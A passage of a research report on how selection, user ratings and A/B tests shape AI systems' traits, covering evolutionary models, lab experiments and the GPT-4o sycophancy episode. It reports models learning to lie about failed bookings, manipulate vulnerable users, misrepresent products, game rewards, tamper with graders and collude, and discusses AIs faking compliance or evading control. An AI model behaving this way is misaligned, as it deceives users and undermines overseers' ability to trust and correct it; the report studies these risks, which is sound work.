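In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Boudry, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection emerges by itself. Tierra is an example of an ecosystem. It was a contained simulation in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and some evolved into parasites.

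They warn that some current methods are getting closer to an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result on benchmarks. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks, so people still decide what succeeds.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also question the comparison with farm animals. Farmers selected for traits such as fur color or the taste of milk, which don't affect their ability to control the animal, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs only got better at choosing moves, whereas companies have given language models email accounts and longer assignments as those models improved.

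Their paper also points out that AI has many breeders. A developer may select for docility, while a platform that uses the model may select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that this was normal in domestication, when thousands of farmers bred crops and dogs for their own purposes, and that such variety makes it less likely that all AIs will evolve toward the same selfish type. But the breeders' interests may overlap on autonomy, since a bank, a software company and a spammer could all benefit from an agent that needs less supervision.

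Boudry published a short version of these arguments, *Domesticated, not feral*, in the same journal in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution causes harm too, such as the deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that more nuclear power could have prevented. The three had also argued that people will be able to judge complex AI only by its outward behavior. Boudry grants this but notes that animal breeders worked that way for thousands of years.

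The disagreement is also about whether AI systems have drives of their own. Boudry maintains that language models have none and would wait forever if nobody asked them anything. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly contrasts organisms, which must maintain themselves to survive, with language models, which get their goals from users' prompts. This may be a good reason to doubt that language models are selfish, but it matters less for autonomy, since a timer is enough to start Duet's regular checks of its user's apps. Ramsey and Tao have also argued that selfishness is not the danger.

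Both sides support a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators will struggle to apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, since a model that cannot evolve alone might be part of a system that can.

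### Two formal models

Hendrycks made the case in words, and the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a mathematical model in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution. Cowen wanted the model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least early on. He also wanted it to include principal–agent contracts, which an employer uses to reward a worker whose effort it cannot fully observe. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants.

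Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers AIs that write their own successors. Program *m* produces program *n* with probability Q(n,m), which humans do not control. They do control f(m), the computing resources for the descendants of *m*. If y(m) is the amount of program *m* in one round, the amount of *n* in the next is:

new y(n) = sum over all m of Q(n,m) × f(m) × y(m)

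Successors can differ greatly from their parents, and the same program never appears twice, so the possible histories form a branching tree. Fitness doesn't have to rise. If every program has only one possible successor, and each is worse than the last, humans have nothing better to select. But Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself.

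Harris then supposes that humans sometimes mistake deception for ability, so that fitness equals real usefulness plus a bonus for deception. A program with 7 points of usefulness and 2 of deception will beat an honest one with 8 points of usefulness. Over time, selection favors both usefulness and deception. This is a problem for the domestication argument, because deception evolves even though humans control all reproduction in the model. Autonomy would spread in the same way if it added to fitness, but the model doesn't show that it does, so this would have to be assumed.

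Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment, but agents can attack tests too. Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that about 1,200 agents in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Harris's model also doesn't include AIs communicating with each other or adapting to what their human evaluators do.

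Lo and Zhao's model includes the human response, so it comes closer to what Cowen wanted. Each copy of an AI is either *aligned*, meaning it spends some of its resources on serving humans, or *self-directed*, meaning it spends everything on replication. Copies in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all. Humans can then restore the copies that helped them.

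Selection favors the mixture that grows fastest over many rounds. Growth compounds, so one very bad round can undo several good ones. The invented numbers below show this over four normal rounds and one failure.

| Lineage | Growth in a normal round | Growth in a failure round | Total over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | × 2 | × 0.1 | × 1.6 |
| All aligned | × 1.5 | × 0.8 | × 4.1 |
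| Half of each | × 1.75 | × 0.45 | × 4.2 |

Serving humans slows the lineage's growth in normal rounds but protects it against failure, and the mixture does best. If self-directed copies can restore themselves, so that they also keep 80% of their number after a failure, the self-directed lineage grows by a factor of 12.8 and alignment is no longer an advantage. Alignment also stops being an advantage if humans can't tell the two kinds of copies apart. If humans restore both kinds to 45%, the self-directed lineage grows by a factor of 7.2 and the aligned one by only 2.3.

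Lo and Zhao derive two thresholds, assuming that restoration is the only help humans give. If humans' accuracy in identifying aligned copies falls below the first, selection favors no alignment, even if AIs cannot restore themselves. Selection also favors no alignment if AIs' ability to restore themselves, relative to what humans can provide, exceeds the second, even if humans identify aligned copies perfectly. Self-restoration is much narrower than autonomy as this report defines it. For example, an agent that books flights unprompted but depends on a company's servers and engineers cannot restore itself.

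Alignment can also disappear gradually. As the number of AIs grows, humans may have too little help to give each one, and people may stop checking which AIs deserve it, because whoever checks does the work while everyone benefits. Even if some alignment remains, it may not be enough for humans to survive alongside AI. Penalties work only within a range, since weak ones don't deter self-directed behavior and very strong ones can give AIs more reason to fake compliance or evade control.

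### How much autonomy buyers want

These models concern AIs that reproduce, whereas today's agents spread mainly because people buy them. RAND, an American policy research organization, compared an economy of AI agents with one of AI tools and found that annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher with agents. But the comparison takes the adoption of agents as given, so it cannot show how much autonomy each buyer would choose or who would bear the consequences of the agents' mistakes.

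The researcher Katja Grace argues that buyers want an intermediate degree of agency, because an assistant that asks about everything wastes its employer's time, while one that never asks makes decisions the employer wanted to make. This preference would produce stabilizing selection, in which the market favors moderate agency over either extreme.

However, the intermediate level of autonomy that buyers prefer can rise as agents make fewer mistakes. In the example of the $2 check, the amount above which the buyer wants the agent to ask first rises from $200 to $2,000 when mistakes become ten times rarer. The buyer still prefers an intermediate agent, but one with considerably more autonomy. The preferred level would stop rising if mistakes stopped becoming rarer, if the law required a person to approve certain actions, or if buyers liked making some decisions themselves. None of the theories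 can predict which of these will happen, or at what level of autonomy. Buyers can also choose an intermediate agent only if companies keep selling one.

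## Laboratory experiments that put language models under selection

Researchers can test parts of the theory by setting up a population of language models, deciding which ones succeed, and recording what changes. Unlike an observer of the real market, an experimenter knows exactly what is being selected for and can repeat the process without selection.

### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. In each round, all twenty answered the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each run lasted 25 rounds, and each condition had ten runs.

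Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had any information about how the market paid, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan for the market.

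To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market, or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market. At the start, the average agent was far from meeting either threshold.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
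| Neutral condition | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because the model calculates better when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. The market did not reward wrong answers, but accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so selection for short answers also lowered accuracy. Surviving prompts in the token market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check the work. At the end, the average agent in the token market was still losing about 60 units per round, so the pressure for shorter answers remained.

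Selection in the token market also removed most of the variety. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single one of the twenty original agents, which never happened in the neutral condition. Any further change in those runs had to come from new rewrites of closely related prompts.

### The neutral condition

In the neutral condition, agents had no balances and could not go bankrupt. Each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. In the Price equation, the covariance between success and accuracy was therefore zero on average, leaving only the changes from copying.

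Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. Taken alone, this rise is statistically significant (p = 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05). But Pilgrim and colleagues ran twelve tests, which makes a chance result more likely, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.117. The rise may therefore be chance, though ten runs are too few to rule out a real effect. One plausible cause is that Claude's rewrites of prompts tend to add instructions that lead to longer, more careful answers.

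Selection should not be credited with the entire 57-point rise in the accuracy market, because accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, where prompts were rewritten without selection. The accuracy market still ended higher, at 94% against 67%, which supports an effect of selection on accuracy. The difference in token use, 443 against 383, could be chance. Subtracting one rise in accuracy from the other would not isolate the effect of selection, because the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the neutral condition, so its prompts were rewritten less. The token market is a cleaner comparison because it replaced 1.99 agents per round. Selection there lowered accuracy to 10%, while rewriting alone ended at 67%.

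The real market for AI agents has no neutral condition for comparison, so sales figures alone aren't enough to separate the effect of users' choices from a general tendency in how engineers revise the agents.

The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers chose some of its settings after a pilot. Its token market had no customers who checked the answers. Most buyers would stop using a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the result applies best to work that buyers cannot or do not check.

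### Selection by approval

Other experiments change a model's weights and use simulated users to select for behavior. In an early example, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training on those ratings produced the weights for the next round. Once the ratings leveled off, the researchers examined the checkpoint with the highest ratings, as they expected a company would.

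In one setting, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give the model bad ratings when it mentioned the error, and with training it stopped mentioning it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it kept asking for details or suggested that the weather made the trip a bad idea. In a setting that resembled therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted that encouragement.

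Even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users were open to manipulation and rewarded it, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and manipulate them, while still giving the other users appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by mixing in safety examples, but this did little even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, and in the booking setting it could stop the lies about completed bookings. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching. This is one of the few results in these experiments that resemble initiative, since the user had asked for a ticket, not advice about the trip. Talking users out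 of booking also left the task undone, so an agent selected for approval may learn to look successful without getting more done.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later made messages compete for an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies. Each member compared two messages on the same subject, wrote down some thoughts, and chose one of the messages.

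El and Zou used two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it, and discards the losing message. *Text feedback* also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought. The models passed through the training data only once, so the experiment is closer to one round of selection than to the repeated rounds in the arithmetic market.

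The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. But the first two figures come from different training methods, and the last two come from different models. The table below shows only results from text feedback, with one model per row. Gains are percentage points above an even split when the trained model competed against its untrained version. The other columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

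| Task and model | Gain with the audience | Flagged trait | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
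| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most of the harmful traits increased, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in the election task also rose by two to three points. But the relative increases look large partly because the starting rates were low. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation, for instance, amounts to about four more pitches per thousand, and its sales barely rose. On social media, Llama became more popular while spreading less disinformation.

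El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. The study has no counterpart to the neutral condition, such as training on messages picked by coin flip, so some of the changes might come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of which messages the audience prefers.

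It is also unclear whether deception was a correlated trait here, because it may have been rewarded directly. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The audience never saw that description, so the invented detail may have won customers. False booking confirmations also earned good ratings directly. In the token market, by contrast, a wrong answer had no effect on an agent's balance, so accuracy could fall only because it was linked to token use.

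### Learning from a record of rewards

Agents can also change without being retrained or replaced. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) put a record of past decisions and payoffs in each agent's prompt so that the agent could learn from them in the next round.

In their mathematics experiment, an agent could attempt a problem with a coding tool for 0.7 units or by reasoning alone for 0.2. A right answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On a hard problem, the tool was therefore worth its extra cost if it raised the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. On an easy problem that the agent could solve either way, using the tool wasted 0.5 units.

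After five rounds of experience with easy problems, the model Qwen3-4B used its code tool on 25% of hard problems, down from 45%. A version trained to use the tool fell further, from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy on hard problems dropped from 59% to 45%. Choosing to run code is a form of agency, and easy successes made the agent do it less often, even when it would have helped. Competition on cost could have the same effect on commercial agents, at least until extra steps become cheap.

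Selection requires rival variants, so a single agent that learns from its own record is not a case of it. Another of the experiments, in which eight agents repeatedly decided whether to collude, comes closer. Every agent saw the others' choices and payoffs. An agent's capital grew by 20% if it joined a successful collusion, shrank by 20% if the attempt failed, and stayed the same if it did not take part. When success required two or four colluders, collusion spread over three rounds, even among agents trained against it. When success required six or eight, early failures reduced collusion, often almost to zero. Successful choices spread through imitation, and whether a choice succeeded depended on how many others had made it. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, these agents could see the payoffs and reason about them.

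### Rewarding finished tasks

Most arguments about autonomy assume that selection rewards finished work. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyzes this case mathematically. In each round of its model, every copy of an agent either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment rewards the same choice for all copies, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce.

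Suppose an environment rewards the task in 80% of rounds and good conduct in the other 20%. A lineage whose copies always pursue the task dies out in the first round that rewards conduct. The lineage that grows fastest over time has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% practice good conduct. But in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, the lineage that always pursues the task grows fastest, and it dies out only later, when conduct is rewarded.

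This result depends on severe punishment. If rule-breaking copies still produce 10% of the offspring they otherwise would, the best share of copies pursuing the task rises from 80% to 89%. At 20%, it reaches 100%, so selection favors agents that always pursue the task even when breaking the rule reduces an agent's offspring by four-fifths.

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, though not language models, first in an environment that sometimes rewarded conduct and then in one that rewarded only the task. They measured how often the networks broke the rule in situations where the first environment had never rewarded the task. Networks that learned to predict the rewarded action and kept reviewing their whole history broke it about 12% of the time after 21 exposures to each situation. Similar networks that learned only from the latest observation broke it more than 97%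 of the time after three or four exposures.

Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited because it doesn't include the option of asking the user for clarification. They have not yet run their proposed language model experiment, which would reward task completion but measure rule violations instead of initiative.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a related experiment in which a coding agent worked on a set of software problems for three rounds and summarized the strategies it had used. The researchers then tested its safety with and without those strategies, including how often it refused harmful requests. In a separate test, leading models could see which actions had succeeded before. In more than 60% of cases, they chose the action with the best record even though it harmed the user or others. This shows that the models favored past success over people's interests,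 but not whether the agents had become less likely to ask before acting.

| Study | What varied | What selected or reinforced | What else moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Bankruptcy, through fines for errors or charges for tokens | Accuracy fell in the token market |
| Williams and colleagues | Replies to users | Simulated ratings | Lying and manipulation rose |
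| El and Zou | Competing messages | Choices of a simulated audience | Misrepresentation and populism rose; disinformation varied |
| Han and colleagues | Decisions within and between agents | Recorded payoffs | Tool use and accuracy on hard problems fell |
| Brennan and colleagues | Choice between task and conduct | Reproduction in the model, training in the networks | Rule-breaking rose when only tasks earned rewards |

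The language-model experiments in the table select for accuracy, low cost, approval or payoffs in a game. No study found so far selects language models for completing tasks and then measures how much initiative they take.

### An experiment on initiative

A few changes to the arithmetic market would fill this gap. Twenty agents with the same model and tools but different prompts could reschedule meetings, order supplies and repair programs in a simulated office. Software would check whether each task was complete, and rewritten copies of the most successful agents would replace those that completed too few. Some requests would omit a detail, such as which of two colleagues named Maria to invite, and a simulated user would answer any questions.

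The experimenters would measure initiative on separate tasks that had no effect on survival. They could count how often an agent guessed when it could have asked, and how often it changed something the user hadn't mentioned. *OpenLife* (2026), which follows agents that operate on a budget, separates activity that agents start themselves from their reactions to others, and the same distinction would work here. None of its agents earned enough to keep going before using up a starting balance of $600, so the researchers gave them $15 a day instead. An experiment on selection needs prices that let some agents survive to be copied.

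The time it takes to ask a question could decide whether selection favors asking or guessing. Suppose an agent that always guesses has time for ten tasks and gets eight right. If asking guarantees success, selection will favor guessing when asking leaves time for only seven tasks, and asking when it leaves time for nine. The experiment should therefore include a condition in which users answer instantly, so that questions take no time. If initiative still rose in that condition, it would probably be a correlated trait, because guessing would no longer save time. If initiative rose only when answers were slow, that would suggest selection had favored guessing directly.

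A neutral condition would show whether the rewriting model tends to add initiative even without selection. The experimenters could match the turnover by removing a random agent from the neutral population whenever one failed in the selected population. They would also need more than ten runs, because a 29-point rise in accuracy was not significant with ten. In further conditions, they could penalize unwanted changes at several levels to test whether mild penalties have as little effect as Brennan and colleagues' model predicts.

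Because the agents would inherit their prompts as ordinary text, the researchers could also read which instructions had spread. If an instruction such as "never interrupt the user" became common among the survivors but stayed rare in the neutral population, the researchers could add it to the original prompt and test whether it increased the number of finished tasks.

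## User ratings and A/B tests

The laboratory experiments mostly used simulated users. A company with an AI product on the market can use real users' reactions, either as part of the reward signal during training or to choose between finished versions before a release.

### How a reaction becomes a reward or a release

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can add a heart to a reply they like. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how they turned these hearts into a reward signal:

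1. They labeled a million replies by whether a user had added a heart. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one, so they raised the share in this dataset to one in ten.
2. They trained a reward model to estimate how likely a reply was to get a heart, given the conversation so far.
3. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each new prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made replies like the best one more likely.
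4. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, and the researchers set how much weight the hearts received.

The reward model predicted how users would react to the new replies, so no user had to react to them. Social networks have long ranked posts by similar predictions. Cursor, which makes coding tools, also trains its models on how live users respond.

Pairwise preferences, in which a person sees two replies and picks one, need a different calculation. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives replies A and B the scores r(A) and r(B) and assumes:

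probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model gives two replies with equal scores a 50% chance each of being preferred, and gives a reply that leads by one point a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit people's choices. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so the reward model cannot learn from these choices that somebody disliked both replies. The choices are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favored the same reply only 68% of the time.

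A retention figure, such as the share of users who return the next day, is harder to turn into a reward because it isn't tied to any single reply. Companies can use it to compare whole versions in an A/B test, or look for a faster signal that correlates with it. At Meta, users whose rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it was one of the team's reasons for choosing hearts.

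Meta then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A chatbot trained to earn heart reactions learned to say goodbye, because users often add a heart as they end a conversation. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to a user who had typed gibberish. This was reward hacking, because saying goodbye earned hearts without making the chatbot more useful.

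Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The team therefore also suggested using the score, together with other checks, to block the release of versions that users would like less.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user approval changing a major product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff prepared such updates by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them into one candidate. They put the candidate through automated tests of skill and safety, hands-on "vibe checks" by experienced staff, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and usage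 patterns.

The April candidate combined several changes, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding back *sycophancy* (excessive flattery and agreement).

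An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply two points below an honest one. If a thumbs signal adds 1.5 points for flattery, the honest reply still leads by 0.5. If a different change is made instead and halves the primary signal's penalty, the honest reply leads by one point. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.5, but testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

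For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered users too much and did too much to keep the conversation going. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the team's impressions against good results on everything it did measure. It chose to launch HH, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

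The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising absurd ideas, such as a café for soggy cereal. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Altman acknowledged that this earlier version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Some sycophancy therefore survived, much as a correlated trait does, because it came in the same version as skills OpenAI wanted.

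OpenAI then revised its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks, consider letting volunteers try models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

In this case, a measure favored one of the variants, and that variant affected later versions, at least until the rollback. Users selected for agreeableness, though nobody had specified a flattering assistant, and HH had no new power to act on their behalf. The case shows that ratings and A/B tests can spread an unplanned trait, but it doesn't show that they increase agency.

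### Answering or asking first

Ratings could favor initiative if people prefer an assistant that guesses what they mean over one that asks. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) took 300 conversations in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a donation, and compared each of that person's turns with a version written by GPT-3.5. Human teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8% of their turns, and the model did so in 0.6%. For emotional support, the figures were 3.1% and zero.

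To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, first on sample answers and then on preferences. They tracked how closely the model matched humans in where it used clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments. Training on sample answers had no measurable effect on the match, but preference training steadily worsened it. In the preference data, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones.

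However, a language model supplied these preferences, and training on them made Mistral worse at timing its clarifying questions but did not make it ask fewer. Models trained on human preferences provide more direct evidence. After this training, they used the three kinds of response less often, by an average of 7% with one method and 12% with another.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, offer a speculative explanation: raters usually judge a single reply, and a question looks incomplete until somebody answers it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that hurried raters may also judge by superficial features, which could help a reply that merely looks complete.

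Zhang and colleagues instead simulated the user's answer and the model's next reply before assigning a preference. Suppose ten people ask an ambiguous question about football, and six mean soccer. A direct answer about soccer satisfies only those six, while a clarifying question satisfies all ten if the model then answers each correctly, so the question is preferred. If all ten had meant soccer, the two would tie, and the direct answer would be preferred because the question was unnecessary. Training three small models on these preferences improved a combined measure of correct and complete answers by 4–5% more than training on standard preferences.

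*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to longer conversations. It scored each reply by how well simulated conversations went after it, counting task success, how much text the user had to read and write, and how engaging the exchange was. In one example, a user wanted a program that splits a text into words. An ordinary model wrote one immediately and, without asking, made it also convert everything to lowercase and delete common words. A collaborative model first asked what the user needed. A language model that judged only immediate helpfulness preferred the program, but the questions did better when scored by how the simulated conversations went.

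On a separate set of ambiguous questions, the trained model asked for clarification 53% of the time, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. It also asked more often when the question was already clear (28% compared with 4%). In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Participants rated whole conversations of at least eight turns, so whether ratings favor clarifying questions may depend on when people rate the assistant.

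Research suggests that when a model asks questions matters more than how many it asks. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as models asked more questions, success leveled off and users could answer a smaller share of them. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tested when models ask and found that K2-Think V2 got many answers right but scored badly overall because it took too many turns.

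Another experiment suggests that clarifying questions don't always keep people in control. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people prepared recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. Half first answered two clarifying questions. They were more satisfied and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted more recommendations unchanged, including 52% of those that broke one of the stated requirements, compared with 39% in the other group. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because recommendations after questions fit people's preferences better. But people may still supervise an assistant less when it asks first, even though it shows less initiative.

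Overall, the evidence suggests that ratings of single replies favor guessing, a modest form of initiative. None of these studies involved an agent that could spend money or contact other people, where a wrong guess would harm the user more. Developers can also overrule the ratings. Zheng and colleagues note that assistants increasingly ask questions before they answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic describe such features in their product documentation.

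### Engagement and proactive features

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month in early 2023, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues didn't see why the tracking mattered. In October 2025, less than six months after the GPT-4o rollback, Turley told staff that a newer and safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

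Developers who aim to increase daily use don't necessarily favor more autonomous systems. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a router that automatically sent harder questions to *reasoning models*, which work on a problem for longer before they answer. Among free users, the use of these models rose from under 1% to 7%. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that OpenAI ended the automatic switching on December 11 for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. The Decoder cited an unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of daily users because answers could take minutes. OpenAI said that these users preferred the standard chat. Reasoning models also cost more to run, so the decision may have had more to do with money. If the source is right, though, OpenAI stopped sending these users to models that worked longer on their own partly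 because doing so had reduced daily use.

The choice of metric also affects whether an assistant offers to do more. Both of Meta's heart-trained versions ended their replies with questions such as "How can I help you further?" about half as often as the baseline. HH, which did well on daily returns, tried too readily to continue the conversation. Users often send a heart to end a conversation, whereas return rates measure whether they come back for another. Offering further work shows less initiative than starting it, because the user can decline.

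Less is known about assistants that act before anyone asks. No published A/B test found so far compares an assistant that sends unprompted briefings with one that waits. Such a test would need a better measure than daily use, since a morning briefing gives people a reason to open the app even if they learn nothing useful from it. Annoying notifications could instead make people leave.

Complaints also show that users don't simply want an assistant to do more. In Wu and colleagues' study, one person disliked that an ordinary model "kept coming up with different options", while another complained that it agreed with almost everything. A version told to be proactive asked someone the same questions "over and over". People took longer to finish with that version than with the ordinary model, so its extra questions wasted time.

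### What A/B tests can and cannot show

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so if the groups differ by more than chance can explain, the versions must have caused the difference. Meta's test is good evidence that a weight of 0.3 on hearts increased them, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The evidence for the milder version is weaker. Han and colleagues at Meta estimate, with 95% confidence, that it gained between 1 and 19 hearts per 100,000 replies. But they treated every prompt as independent, even though they had randomized by user and one enthusiastic user may give many hearts. A correct range would probably be wider and could include zero.

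Even a clear result applies only to the metric and period tested. A two-week test cannot show whether people gradually stop checking an assistant's work over a year. It may also miss a harm that has already begun. A company that tested the two conditions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment would find that users of the version with questions were happier and requested fewer changes, so it would probably release that version. It would miss that these users also accepted more wrong recommendations, because it would not know which recommendations were wrong.

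Small A/B tests can miss rare harms. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries equate to 560,000 people. By the standard sample-size formula, a test would need more than two million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in that rate.

User ratings and A/B tests usually leave out people who don't use the product. If an agent reserves tables at three restaurants so that its user can choose later, the user may give it a thumbs-up, but the two restaurants left with empty tables have no way to rate it.

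A trait that nobody measures can change without affecting which version wins an A/B test, or it can help a version win, as sycophancy did. The A/B metrics that OpenAI named in 2025 did not include how often a model acted when it could have asked. If a future version more often acted without asking and users liked the results, those metrics would count in its favor.

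## Training on the records of deployed agents

Few people rate a chatbot's replies, but almost everyone who works with a coding agent leaves signs of what they thought of the result. They keep the code, rewrite it, or send an annoyed message. A company that stores these sessions can train on them without collecting ratings.

### The data flywheel

A *data flywheel* is a loop in which use of a product yields data that train its next version, which attracts more use. For a coding agent, it works roughly like this:

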